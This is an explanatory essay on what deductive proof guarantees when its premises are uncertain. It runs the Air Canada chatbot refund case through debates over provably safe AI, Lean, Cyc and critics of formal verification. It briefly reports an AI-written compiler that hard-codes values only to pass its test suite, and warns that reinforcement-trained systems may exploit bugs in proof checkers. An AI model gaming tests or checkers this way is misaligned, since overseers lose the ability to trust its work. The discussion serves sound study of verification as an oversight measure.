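# Deductive certainty and reliable AI outputs: what a proof guarantees when its premises are uncertain

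## What a valid argument guarantees

Deduction is reasoning from premises, which are statements taken as given, to a conclusion that must be true if the premises are. Mathematicians use it to prove theorems, and computer scientists have long used it to show that a program does what its designers intended. AI systems now write mathematics, programs and answers to customers' questions, and they get some of these wrong, so researchers have asked whether deduction could make the outputs reliable. An AI system would supply a proof with its answer, and a separate program would check the proof. How much this achieves depends on the premises. Some researchers hold that proof can make AI outputs reliable. Others hold that it only moves the doubt into the premises, and a third group holds that a proof is worth having as long as somebody measures that doubt.

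A premise is a statement taken as given in an argument. An argument is valid if its conclusion cannot be false when all its premises are true, and sound if it is valid and its premises are in fact true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example of an argument that is valid but not sound: all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, and so all toasters are time-travel devices. The conclusion would have to be true if both premises were, but neither premise is true.

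Most logicians hold that validity depends only on an argument's form. With letters in place of the nouns, the toaster argument becomes "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C". Every argument of that form is valid, whatever the letters stand for. Deduction suits machines because a program can check an argument's form without any information about toasters, but for the same reason the check cannot find a false premise.

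### One refund, argued twice

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows what this means in practice. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are lower prices for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot answered that passengers who had "already travelled" could still apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But according to a page of the website linked in that answer, the policy did not cover requests made after the travel was complete.

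Moffatt flew to Toronto on 12 November, applied for the lower fare on the 17th and flew home on the 18th. Air Canada did not refund the difference, though one of its representatives admitted in February that the chatbot had provided "misleading words". The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

With the facts of the outbound ticket filled in, the chatbot's answer makes a valid argument:

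1. Every bereavement request that reaches Air Canada within 90 days of the ticket's issue earns the lower fare, even if the passenger has already flown.
2. Moffatt's request reached Air Canada within 90 days of the ticket's issue.
3. Therefore Moffatt's request earns the lower fare.

The rule on the linked page makes another:

1. Every bereavement request that reaches Air Canada after the travel is complete fails to earn the lower fare.
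2. Moffatt's request reached Air Canada after the travel was complete.
3. Therefore Moffatt's request fails to earn the lower fare.

Both arguments are valid and have the form "every A is B, this is an A, so this is B", but their conclusions contradict each other. The argument from the chatbot's rule is unsound because Air Canada had no such rule. The reasoning contains no mistake, so the error can only be found by looking up the airline's policy.

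Even with the correct rule, the argument also needs a true factual premise. Moffatt made the request on 17 November and flew back the next day, so if the round trip counts as one journey, the travel was not yet complete. The tribunal did not have to settle this, because the claim depended on the misleading answer, not on what the fare rules allowed.

### True conclusions from false premises

A valid argument with a false premise may have a false conclusion, as Moffatt's did, or a true one. Suppose another bereaved passenger buys a ticket and asks for the lower fare the next day, a week before flying. The chatbot's rule implies that she qualifies, and she does if she meets the airline's other conditions. The rule gives the right answer for every such passenger who asks before flying and the wrong answer only for those who ask afterwards. An employee who tested the chatbot with questions from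 people still planning their trips could have gone on for months without finding the error.

So a true conclusion does not prove that the premises were true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that finding a flaw in an argument, such as a false premise, does not show that its conclusion is false either, because some other argument may support it. But if a valid argument has a false conclusion, at least one of its premises is false. When Air Canada's staff told Moffatt that the airline did not accept late applications, it followed that the chatbot's rule or the dates were wrong, and the dates were easy to check. In a proof with several hundred premises, the same discovery would leave several hundred premises to check.

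The discussion so far treats premises as simply true or false. The definition of validity does not specify how probable a conclusion is when its premises are only probable.

### Contradictory premises

For a time Air Canada's website carried both rules. Anyone who took the whole site as premises could have derived both conclusions about Moffatt's request, and from them any statement at all. Let P stand for "Moffatt's request earns the lower fare" and Q for any statement, such as "Air Canada owes Moffatt a million dollars".

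1. P. (This follows from the chatbot's rule.)
2. Not P. (This follows from the rule on the linked page.)
3. P or Q. (This follows from line 1, since an "or" statement is true if either part is.)
4. Q. (This follows from lines 2 and 3: one of the two parts is true, and it is not P.)

The same four lines prove that Air Canada does not owe Moffatt a million dollars, if Q stands for that instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) credits the argument to William of Soissons, a twelfth-century logician, though it is now named after C. I. Lewis. The same encyclopedia's entry on standard modern logic, *Classical Logic* (2000), proves the result differently. It starts by assuming that Q is false. The premises still yield both P and not P, and an assumption that leads to a contradiction must be rejected, so Q is true.

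An argument with contradictory premises is valid whatever its conclusion. Many people find this a cheat at first, and some logicians agree, but it follows from the definition of validity. An argument is invalid only if its premises could all be true while its conclusion was false, and contradictory premises cannot all be true. The guarantee still holds for such an argument, but it is worthless because it only applies when all the premises are true.

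This problem affects any computer that stores a large body of information and draws inferences from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such stores often contain contradictions, because someone typed an entry wrongly or because the information came from several sources, and that no general algorithm finds them all. An undetected contradiction can then produce spurious answers to unrelated questions. Paraconsistent logics block the derivation, many of them by rejecting the step to line 4. Their defenders point out that scientists already reason in a similar way. In Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, an electron circled the nucleus without radiating energy, but Maxwell's equations, which were part of the same theory, required it to radiate. Physicists did not infer arbitrary claims about electrons from this contradiction.

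A contradiction shows that at least one premise is false, which the chatbot's rule alone did not show, but it does not show which one. The Civil Resolution Tribunal made a similar point when it found that Air Canada had not explained why its bereavement travel page was any more trustworthy than its chatbot, and that a customer had no reason to know which part of the website was accurate.

### Exceptions that nobody wrote down

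In classical logic, the standard system that most textbooks teach, a conclusion that follows from a set of premises also follows from any larger set that contains them. Logicians call this property monotonicity. It holds because every premise used in the original derivation is still there, so the derivation still works.

In everyday reasoning, new information can lead people to withdraw a conclusion. The standard example, also used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001), is a bird named Tweety. Most people infer that Tweety flies when told that Tweety is a bird, then withdraw that inference when told that Tweety is a penguin. A program that uses classical logic with the premise "all birds fly" cannot do this. If someone adds that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins do not fly, the program can still derive that Tweety flies, and can now also derive that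 Tweety does not fly.

The same is true of the chatbot's rule. If we add the airline's exclusion of late requests as a premise, we can still derive that Moffatt's request earns the lower fare, but now we also have a contradiction. To get the right answer, we have to rewrite the rule so that it covers only requests that arrive before the travel is complete. Leaving the exclusion out is more dangerous, because the derivation then goes through with no sign that anything is missing, whereas someone might notice a contradiction.

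Non-monotonic logics allow a program to retract a conclusion when new information arrives. Many of them let a more specific rule override a more general one, so a rule about penguins overrides a rule about birds. Legal reasoning also has priorities, such as a later law prevailing over an earlier one. Some of these methods can also handle contradictions. One finds the largest groups of premises that contain no contradiction and keeps only what follows from the premises that all these groups share. Applied to the two statements about Moffatt's request and the undisputed statement that Air Canada offers bereavement fares, it would keep the undisputed statement and drop the other two. Non-monotonic logics gain this flexibility by giving up the guarantee that a valid argument provides. The premises that Tweety is a bird and that birds usually fly support only the conclusion that Tweety probably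 or typically flies, and both premises can be true even if Tweety does not fly.

### Formal languages and the programs that work on them

The logical form of an English sentence is often unclear. The chatbot's answer addressed customers who "need to travel immediately or have already travelled and would like to submit" a ticket, and the grammar doesn't settle whether the "and" applies to both groups or only to the people who had already travelled. The difference is harmless here but might not be in a contract. Logicians therefore use artificial languages in which brackets remove such ambiguities. Translating a statement from ordinary language into one of these languages is called formalization, and mistakes in the translation can introduce false premises.

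A specification is a formal statement of what a program or system must do or avoid. A specification for an airline's chatbot might forbid it from offering fares that the airline's rules exclude.

A solver is a program that checks whether a set of formal statements is consistent or entails another statement, though it sometimes returns "unknown". A solver would report a contradiction if it were given the dates of Moffatt's flights and both of the website's rules. If it were given the dates and only the chatbot's rule, it would report that the refund follows.

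A proof checker is a program that accepts or rejects a formal proof step by step. Logicians also call a checker "sound" if it accepts no proof of a statement that does not follow from the premises. The tribunal's decision contains two addition errors that a checker would catch. Moffatt paid $794.98 and $845.38 for the two tickets, a total of $1,640.36, but the calculation of damages starts from $1,630.36. The lower outbound fare of $380, plus $62.12 in charges and $22.11 in tax, comes to $464.23, but the decision has $474.23. On the tribunal's own figures, the damages should have been $670.88, which is $20 more than it awarded. The prices and taxes, which were the premises of the calculation, were correct. A checker would have rejected both of the tribunal's sums but accepted the chatbot's argument for the refund, which was valid but relied on a false premise.

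### Deduction, induction and language models

Stanford University's *Validity and Invalidity, Soundness and Unsoundness* defines a deductive argument as one whose premises, if true, are claimed to guarantee its conclusion, and an inductive argument as one whose premises are claimed only to provide some grounds for it. Most reasoning outside mathematics is inductive, including most of the reasoning in Moffatt's case. The tribunal asked only whether the claims were more likely true than not. It accepted $380 as the price of a bereavement fare because Moffatt remembered roughly that figure from a telephone call, and because Air Canada, which was in the best position to know, offered no other figure. An airline with a better figure would probably have produced it, so the inference was reasonable, but its conclusion could still be false even if all its premises were true.

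A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece according to probabilities it has learned from a large body of text. Air Canada's chatbot may or may not have been one, since the airline gave the tribunal no information about the chatbot's nature. A language model could certainly produce the same answer and set it out as two premises, a "therefore" and a conclusion, but this layout would not make the answer more reliable. Training can make valid steps very frequent in a model's output, and almost universal in some subjects, but it does not rule out invalid steps, which can look exactly like valid ones. A person who relies on the output without checking it is therefore reasoning by induction from the model's past record, even when the text has the form of a deduction.

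If a sound proof checker has accepted every step, the conclusion follows from the premises, whether a logician, a language model or a random process produced the text. The checker doesn't test the premises themselves, so a person or another program still has to find out from Air Canada whether it ever had a 90-day rule.

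## The case that proof can make AI outputs reliable

Those who put the most trust in proof know that a checker cannot test premises. They argue that if a program can check every step from the premises to the output, people only have to examine the premises. People can then ignore how the AI system arrived at its answer, and whether it was competent or honest.

*Provably safe systems* (2023), by Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research in Palo Alto, makes the most far-reaching proposal. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to run powerful AI systems only as software that carries a proof that it meets human requirements. They write that however intelligent a system becomes, it "cannot prove a mathematical falsehood or do what is provably ...". Their case rests on four claims, which others share: checking a proof is much easier than finding one, the check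 works no matter who wrote the proof, a proof covers every input, and people can trace a wrong result to a premise.

### Finding a proof and checking one

Finding a formal proof can take far longer than checking one, because a proof is a string of symbols and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length. If a proof takes 20 steps, with ten possible moves at each, a blind search might have to try 10^20 sequences of moves, but a checker only has to look at 20 steps. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, compares the search to looking for a needle in a haystack, which takes much longer to find than to identify. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, that is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof.

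The search for a proof becomes much shorter if the prover can guess a halfway point. Forty yes-or-no choices have about a trillion combinations, but two separate searches of twenty choices each have only about two million in total. Tegmark and Omohundro expected language models to supply such halfway points, because good programmers already have a piece-by-piece argument for why their code works.

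In November 2025 Tegmark reported that AI systems given only a specification could write both a program and its proof in 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification. The success rate was 44% in the programming language Rust and 27% in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. These figures measure how often the systems completed the task, not how often an accepted program was wrong. A weak prover completes fewer tasks, but a sound checker still rejects any invalid proof it writes.

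### Why the author of a proof does not matter

Leonardo de Moura started Lean in 2013 and is chief architect at the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops it. He also works for Amazon Web Services. In his Stanford talk *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, de Moura (2026) defined a number n as odd if n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k, then offered a proof that 3 is odd using k = 2. Lean's kernel rejects the proof because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5, and it would do so whoever wrote the proof.

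Tegmark and Omohundro are drawn to proof mainly because a proof checker's result doesn't depend on the AI system's intentions. Developers have no reliable way to establish that a very capable system has good intentions.

The guarantee then depends on the proof checker, or kernel, being sound. De Moura warns that AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, will exploit every shortcut, so they could exploit a bug in the kernel. Lean's developers keep the kernel small and encourage other people to write their own. A Lean presentation from June 2026 lists versions in C++, Rust and Lean itself. If one kernel accepts a proof and another rejects it, at least one of them has a bug, which its developers might not have found otherwise.

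### Every input, not a sample

Testers can only try some of the inputs that a program may receive. An interview with de Moura in The Peterman Post opens with a remark by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Conclusions from tests also depend on conditions staying the same. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in. Its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but the rate may rise if other drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them.

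AI systems make testing harder because they can learn to pass the tests and little else. Anthropic used AI agents to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a machine. According to *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026), the compiler contains fixed values whose only purpose is to satisfy its test suite.

De Moura's main example of the alternative is zlib, a widely used library for compressing data. Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO had Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI model, rewrite it in Lean. The new version passed the library's existing tests, and Claude then proved that

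decompress(compress(d, l)) = d

for every compression level l and every string of bytes d shorter than 1,073,741,824 bytes, or one gibibyte. There are more than 10^240 strings of just 100 bytes, so no amount of testing could establish this.

The theorem covered every input below the size limit, although slides from the following month (de Moura, 2026, *Lean*) described the code as proved correct "for every possible input". The limit was a by-product of how Claude built the proof, and the Lean presentation from June shows a version in which the user sets it. The theorem also does not require the compressed data to be smaller than the original, so a compressor that returned every file unchanged would satisfy it if the decompressor did the same.

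### Tracing an error to a premise

A formal proof comes with a complete list of its premises, unlike a language model's unaided answer. If the conclusion turns out to be false, an investigator can work through that list. De Moura goes too far in writing that if verified software fails, "you know exactly which assumption failed", because a false conclusion shows only that some premise is false.

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, want AI systems to be able to account for every answer. Their example is Cyc, which Lenat's company, Cycorp, had been building for four decades. Cycorp's staff wrote tens of millions of rules of everyday knowledge in a formal language, and Cyc can show each reasoning step behind an answer, with the source of every fact and rule.

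Suppose someone asks Cyc whether a person watching their daughter take her first step is smiling. Cyc's rules include the following: a daughter is one's child, people love their children, a first step is a significant accomplishment, an accomplishment by someone you love makes you happy, and happy people smile. Cyc assumes that the person is not smiling, derives a contradiction from the rules, and concludes that the person is smiling. If the person turns out to be frowning, the record of the proof shows which rules could be at fault.

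Every step in Cyc's reasoning is valid, but most of its rules are only usually true. Lenat and Marcus therefore put "theorem proving" in quotation marks and describe the result as a strong argument, not a guaranteed theorem. They warn that errors become more likely in long chains of such rules. Cyc also searches for arguments on both sides of a question and generally gives priority to the more specific one. For example, if most Spaniards speak Spanish at home but most people in Vitoria speak Basque, it concludes that Fred from Vitoria probably speaks Basque.

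Lenat and Marcus propose that a system like Cyc should check what language models write, and that language models should help translate English into Cyc's formal language. The translation was still poor in 2023. When they asked GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to translate a question about whether "you" had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date, in its translation the date touched the object.

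Cycorp stood to gain from this proposal, because *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* largely argues for the company's own system, Cyc. Outsiders would have difficulty checking that argument. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes Cyc as proprietary and its reception outside the company as lukewarm.

### A gate between the model and the customer

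An airline that wanted to avoid another case like Moffatt's could put a proof checker between its chatbot and its customers:

1. Employees write the fare rules in a formal language. They add a specification: the chatbot may promise a fare only if the promise follows from the rules and the customer's booking.
2. A language model reads the customer's question and proposes an answer with a formal proof.
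3. The checker goes through the proof step by step.
4. The customer receives the answer only if the checker accepts the proof.

In January 2026, Byron Cook, an Amazon vice-president who leads AWS's Automated Reasoning Group, described a chatbot that would book tickets and provide an "artifact that can be checked independently" to show why its decisions were right (Nihill, *AWS’s Automated Reasoning Group has a way to fight AI hallucinations*).

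The model must not be able to choose an easier statement to prove. Tegmark and Omohundro let AI systems write the program and the proof but not the checker, and they keep the specification under human control. Lean has a tool called Comparator for judging submissions in which a model fills gaps in a statement someone else wrote. In de Moura's example, the model has to supply a number and a proof that the number is greater than 37, so a submission with 38 passes.

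**Accept** means that the answer follows from the rules the employees wrote. If they had written down the chatbot's 90-day rule by mistake, the gate would have accepted the false promise to Moffatt.

When a proof checker rejects a proof, the answer may still be right. De Moura's deliberately bad proof that 3 is odd failed, even though 3 is odd. The model can therefore try again, and de Moura wants proof tools to help it by reporting after each step what remains to be proved and which facts are available. Some tools can also show that the answer itself is wrong. For example, Veil, which Ilya Sergey's group at the National University of Singapore built to check how networked computers coordinate, can produce a specific sequence of events in which the required property fails.

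The result is **unknown** when a solver or proving program runs out of time before it finds either a proof or a counterexample. Lenat reported that Cyc's general theorem prover, used only as a last resort, had timed out on more than a million queries in a row, and that his team had turned it off about ten years earlier. Lenat and Marcus stress that failing to prove a statement is different from proving it false. For example, a chatbot that cannot prove that a customer qualifies for a fare should not tell her that she doesn't qualify.

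Meijer (2026), in *Return of the Theorem*, proposes that AI agents take no action without a proof, in advance, that it is safe. Under this policy, an action is blocked if the prover can't decide whether it is safe, just as if the prover had rejected it. This is workable for an airline chatbot, which can pass the customer to an employee. But if the prover is weak, employees will end up answering most of the questions. Blocking every answer would prevent all of the chatbot's errors but make it useless.

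### The Guaranteed Safe AI architecture

Blocking an action can itself be dangerous. A self-driving car on a motorway cannot switch off its controller whenever a proof is missing. Dalrymple and colleagues, whose 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and the Stanford computer scientist Clark Barrett, therefore add a trustworthy backup system that can bring the car to a safe state. Their design extends the gate to AI systems that act in the physical world, and it has three main components:

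- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which sets out the effects that are acceptable
- a verifier, which supplies a guarantee that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes

For an AI system that translates programs from C into Rust, the world model can be quite small, describing the inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. For a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA, the world model has to describe how molecular structure relates to disease. The specification requires the system to refuse sequences that could help someone make a pathogen, and the verifier has to show that the risk from each accepted sequence stays below a set limit.

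Dalrymple and colleagues grade all three components. World models run from Level 0, where the assumptions are merely implicit in the training data, through black-box simulators and models that experts have fully audited, to models verified against the laws of physics at Level 4. At Level 5 there is no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. Specifications run from none at all to a complete account of everything that humans might want. The scale for verifiers has eleven levels:

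| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1–3 | Results of tests, which may be improvised, standardised or randomly generated from a template |
| 4–5 | An automated search for inputs that cause failures, which at Level 5 also uses the system's internal states |
| 6–7 | A search that would cover every possible input if it ran forever, and at Level 7 concentrates first on likely failures |
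| 8 | The same, with a figure for how much remains uncovered after a limited time |
| 9 | An upper bound on the probability of failure that the true probability never exceeds, including proofs that it is zero |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

In their view, strong guarantees start at Level 8. Even a Level 9 verifier may show only that the probability of failure is at most, say, one in a million, rather than that failure is impossible. They consider Level 9 enough for formal proofs, because people need to understand the checker but don't need to read the proof.

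These probabilities hold within the world model, which may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for this. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved the system safe within the model for n steps. Then the system should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000.

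A conservative model, which allows for more behaviours than will occur, reduces the risk of error. Nobody can predict exactly what a pedestrian will do, but the model can include a range of possible movements, and the verifier can require the car to be safe under each of them. The proof is then more likely to apply, though the car may have to drive more slowly. Engineers can also monitor the system for signs that the model is inaccurate, or approve it only for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. Whether anyone can build good enough models of people and societies is disputed.

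### What the supporters claim

Tegmark and Omohundro call proof the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that a statement has a proof if it is true in every situation that fits the premises. If a safety property has no proof, then some situation fits the premises and violates the property, and a hostile AI system might find it. The argument works when the premises completely describe a computer program. For a lock or a laboratory, the premises may allow situations that could never occur, so the lack of a proof may only show that the premises are too weak. In practice, people often know only that they have not found a proof, and one may still exist.

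In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro promise a proof that an AI system meets its specification, not that it will never harm anyone. They don't claim to know how to specify "Don't harm humans", and suggest starting with requirements that are easier to state, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation is working with the Lean FRO to verify the protocol of the messaging app Signal. Dalrymple and colleagues are more cautious about the "only path", despite the overlap in authors. They recommend a portfolio of methods that includes testing, and accept that their approach may not be the only route to quantitative guarantees.

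Cook leaves it to people to decide "what should be true and not true", and he told Nihill that automated reasoning is less useful for ambiguous questions. For example, he said it could not answer who shaves a barber who shaves all the men in town who don't shave themselves. If the barber shaves only those men, a solver would correctly report that the description contradicts itself, but that does not answer the question. Nihill illustrates Cook's approach with the argument that sharks are fish, no fish live on land, and so sharks do not live on land. The argument is valid and its conclusion is true, but its second premise is questionable because mudskippers are fish that spend much of their time on land.

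De Moura speaks of a "mathematical guarantee", but he also asks who decides what "correct" means. He says that a specification for a medical device or a voting system encodes values as well as logic. In his view, formal specifications make such questions explicit but don't settle them.

Barrett is co-founder and co-chief executive of &Truth, a start-up that builds AI systems to verify software. He told Cade Metz of *The New York Times* in 2026 that the formal methods behind recent AI proofs in mathematics could also verify software. Metz wrote that AI could, in theory, prove that an application has no bugs. He added that somebody must first specify how the application should behave, and that designers cannot anticipate everything that will happen once people start using it.

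Cook and de Moura work for Amazon, and the Lean presentation lists Barrett under both Stanford and Amazon. Amazon and &Truth would both benefit if more customers wanted verified software. This is a reason for caution about forecasts such as de Moura's that verified code could shorten the certification of aircraft and medical devices from years to weeks, though not a reason to doubt a proof that anyone can check.

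## The case that proof only moves the problem to the premises

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a tool that tests Python programs on randomly chosen inputs. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a 2024 talk to AI safety researchers, he objected to the Guaranteed Safe AI design, which has a world model, a specification and a verifier, on the grounds that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to convince him that the world model matches the real world closely enough and that the verification is sound.

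His objection applies to any proof about an AI system's output. Suppose an engineer doubts an output and the system's developers respond with a proof. Written out in full, their argument is:

1. If the world behaves as the model describes, the output meets the specification.
2. The world behaves as the model describes.
3. Any output that meets the specification is acceptable.
4. Therefore the output is acceptable.

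A proof checker can establish line 1. Lines 2 and 3 are premises, so if the engineer still doubts the output after seeing the proof, she must doubt one of them or the checker. Supporters of proof accept this, but they and their critics disagree about how much it helps to replace doubts about the output with doubts about lines 2 and 3.

Hatfield-Dodds thinks that the gain is often small or negative. His example is Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. He says this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because biologists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. He would rather developers did threat modelling directly, which means listing their concerns and explaining why each would or would not be a problem. A threat model also rests on premises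 about the world, and the people writing it can overlook a danger as easily as people building a world model can. But they don't have to translate those premises into a formal language, which is an advantage if the translation would not make the premises more accurate.

He also argues that even a small neural network, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for current verification tools. Researchers can simplify the task by treating the computer's floating-point numbers as real numbers, but that premise is false. In Python, for example, adding 1 to 10^16 as a floating-point number gives 10^16 again. He also objects to proposals to build verified tools instead of generally capable AI. He likes the tools, but he expects machine learning to outperform them at some tasks, and he points out that anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next. Despite the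 title of his talk, he wants formal verification to be one of several methods and objects mainly to exaggerated claims for it.

### Proofs that nobody reads

Computer scientists had a similar argument in the 1970s and 1980s about whether anyone could prove a program correct. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that even in mathematics a proof does not create confidence by itself. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found the flaw eleven years later. In another case, an American and a Japanese group of topologists announced contradictory results, exchanged proofs, and could not find a mistake in each other's work. The Japanese group went back to reconsider its proof only after a third group had reached the American result by a different method.

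On this account, mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues discuss it, referees read it, and other people restate, generalise and use it. De Millo and colleagues added a second premise, that nobody will do this for the proof of a program. They argued that such proofs are "long and involved but shallow", and that a proof about one program may have nothing to do with a proof about the next. They imagined a 300-line program with a 20,000-line proof. They concluded that verification could not increase anyone's confidence in software.

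Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who replied in a *Letter to the Editor*, later wrote that the paper made excellent observations but drew some wrong conclusions. He thought it had contrasted a reasonable kind of engineering that ignored verification with a view of verification that only its most naive proponents held. In *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, John McCarthy (1989) rejected the second premise. He wrote that researchers had known from the beginning that the proofs would be too long and dull for people to check, and had always meant computers to check them.

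De Millo and colleagues considered automatic verifiers but wrongly ruled them out. They predicted that for any real program, the message on the screen "will never read 'VERIFIED'". Yet a survey from the 1980s, *Program Verification*, already reported a mechanically verified network interface of more than 4,200 lines, and Lean has now accepted Claude's proof about a version of zlib. No person has to read such a proof for it to count. People still have to trust the checker, but one checker serves many proofs, so it can go through the kind of social process that De Millo and colleagues described. They recommended something similar themselves, which was to build general structures that many people would reuse and examine.

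Two of their other objections do not depend on who reads the proof. The first is that people's requirements for a program start out informal, so somebody has to translate them into a formal specification, and no formal proof can cover that step. The translation may be enormous. The payroll of the French national railway needed more than 3,000 pay rates, including one for going uphill and another for downhill.

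Another argument is that a proof that a program meets its specification is useful only if the two have separate origins. In practice, programmers who find a mismatch change whichever seems wrong, using what they know of the other, until the two match. An AI system that writes both can make the same mistake in both, and the proof will still succeed. This is a reason to keep the specification under human control, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose, though a person who adjusts it every time a proof fails may make it depend on the program again.

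De Millo and colleagues also feared that a proof would make designers careless. The designers of Euclid, a programming language for verified software, left out provisions for handling errors while a program runs, because they expected every Euclid program to be verified. If a premise of such a proof is false, nothing in the program limits the damage. The backup system in the Guaranteed Safe AI design is meant to limit such damage.

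### The model and the world

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The officers who met to assess the threat doubted it, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals, a possibility the system's designers had not foreseen.

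In *The Limits of Correctness*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) thought that a proof that the warning system was correct would not have prevented the false alarm, in which it mistook the moon for missiles. Designers model the part of the world that interests them, then write both the specification and the program in terms of that model. If the model leaves out the moon, so does the specification, and a program that makes this mistake can still satisfy it.

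Smith's argument has three premises. Every model leaves things out, because a model that included everything would be too complicated to use. Computers act in the real world, which includes everything the model left out. And a proof relates the program only to the specification, so it cannot show that what the designers left out was unimportant. He therefore wanted computer scientists to replace the term "correctness" with "relative consistency", meaning that two formal descriptions agree.

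Even without any outside world, the descriptions can agree and both be wrong. Smith imagines a program that splits a number C into two factors, with this specification:

Given C, produce A and B such that A × B = C.

Suppose a specification requires a program to take a number C and return two numbers, A and B, whose product is C. The programmer proves that the program meets this specification, then enters 14, expecting 2 and 7. The program returns 1 and 14. The programmer adds the conditions that A ≠ 1 and B ≠ 1, and a program that returns −1 and −14 meets the new specification too. Requiring both factors to be whole numbers greater than 1 would exclude that answer, but no such factors exist when C is a prime number such as 7, so the specification also has to state what the program should do with primes.

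Smith's other example is a contract for a refrigerator. A buyer might specify the temperature, volume, power consumption and price, but forget to rule out a refrigerator that flings projectiles when someone opens the door. The specification can also be too strict. If it requires a temperature between 3 and 6 degrees at all times, every refrigerator violates it when unplugged. People who write contracts rely on the other party's common sense, which a proof checker lacks, to fill such gaps.

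He still saw value in proofs, because trying to construct one forces programmers to make their model explicit, and they often find bugs along the way. But he regarded a proof as "added insurance" on top of experience with the system in real use. He pointed out that simulations have the same weakness, because they also rely on a model.

McCarthy replied by dividing the specification in two, using the example of a program that controls landings at an airport. The first specification covers only what the program does: it must not clear an aircraft to land until the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program meets it is a purely mathematical question. The second specification is that the aircraft land safely, which also depends on the sensors and the radio, on pilots obeying instructions, and on there being no aircraft outside the system. Engineers can prove that the first implies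 the second, but only within a theory of how pilots and aircraft behave. Smith's gap remains, but with the specifications separated, engineers can see which claims depend on the world and what they are assuming about it.

Smith remarked that verification could handle programs of only several hundred lines, and machine checking has since passed that limit. It has not weakened his main argument, because a checker is no better placed than a person to notice that a model leaves out the moon. The Guaranteed Safe AI design comes a little closer to answering him. Smith observed that the model behind a program is usually an abstraction that nobody writes down separately. Dalrymple and colleagues want experts to write the world model down and examine it, which would at least give someone a chance to notice such an omission.

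### A theorem about a program and a fact about a machine

In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance was impossible even in theory. Mathematicians can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is an abstract object. But a running program is part of a physical machine, and people can learn how a physical machine behaves only from experience, which never gives certainty. A proof about the algorithm therefore can't guarantee what the machine will do.

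The argument matters only if somebody expected such a guarantee. Ten verification researchers, including Nancy Leveson, denied that anyone did in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), which called Fetzer's target a straw man and his article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". Fetzer answered that he was attacking claims in the work of Dijkstra and of Tony Hoare, a founder of the field. Hoare had written that all the consequences of executing a program could, in principle, be found from its text by deduction. The mathematician Richard Dudley later noticed that the version being quoted omitted Hoare's qualification "in any given environment". Even in the full sentence, it is unclear whether Hoare meant a physical environment or a mathematical model of one.

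The logician Jon Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), reviewed the more careful replies to Fetzer. William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young argued that a logic gate, the basic component of a computer's circuits, behaves so much like its mathematical counterpart that Fetzer's objection hardly matters. They wanted accurate predictions of how programs would behave, not certainty. John Dobson and Brian Randell thought verification researchers had oversold their work, but they also thought Fetzer had overlooked that a proof can be good evidence for a claim without making it certain.

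Barwise concluded that Fetzer was right about the limits, but that all applied mathematics has the same limits. An engineer who calculates the load on a bridge also relies on a model that no one can prove true. Models of computers are better than most, because people design computers to behave like the models. Barwise worried much more about models of a computer's surroundings and users, and wrote that modelling the solar system is "a piece of cake" by comparison.

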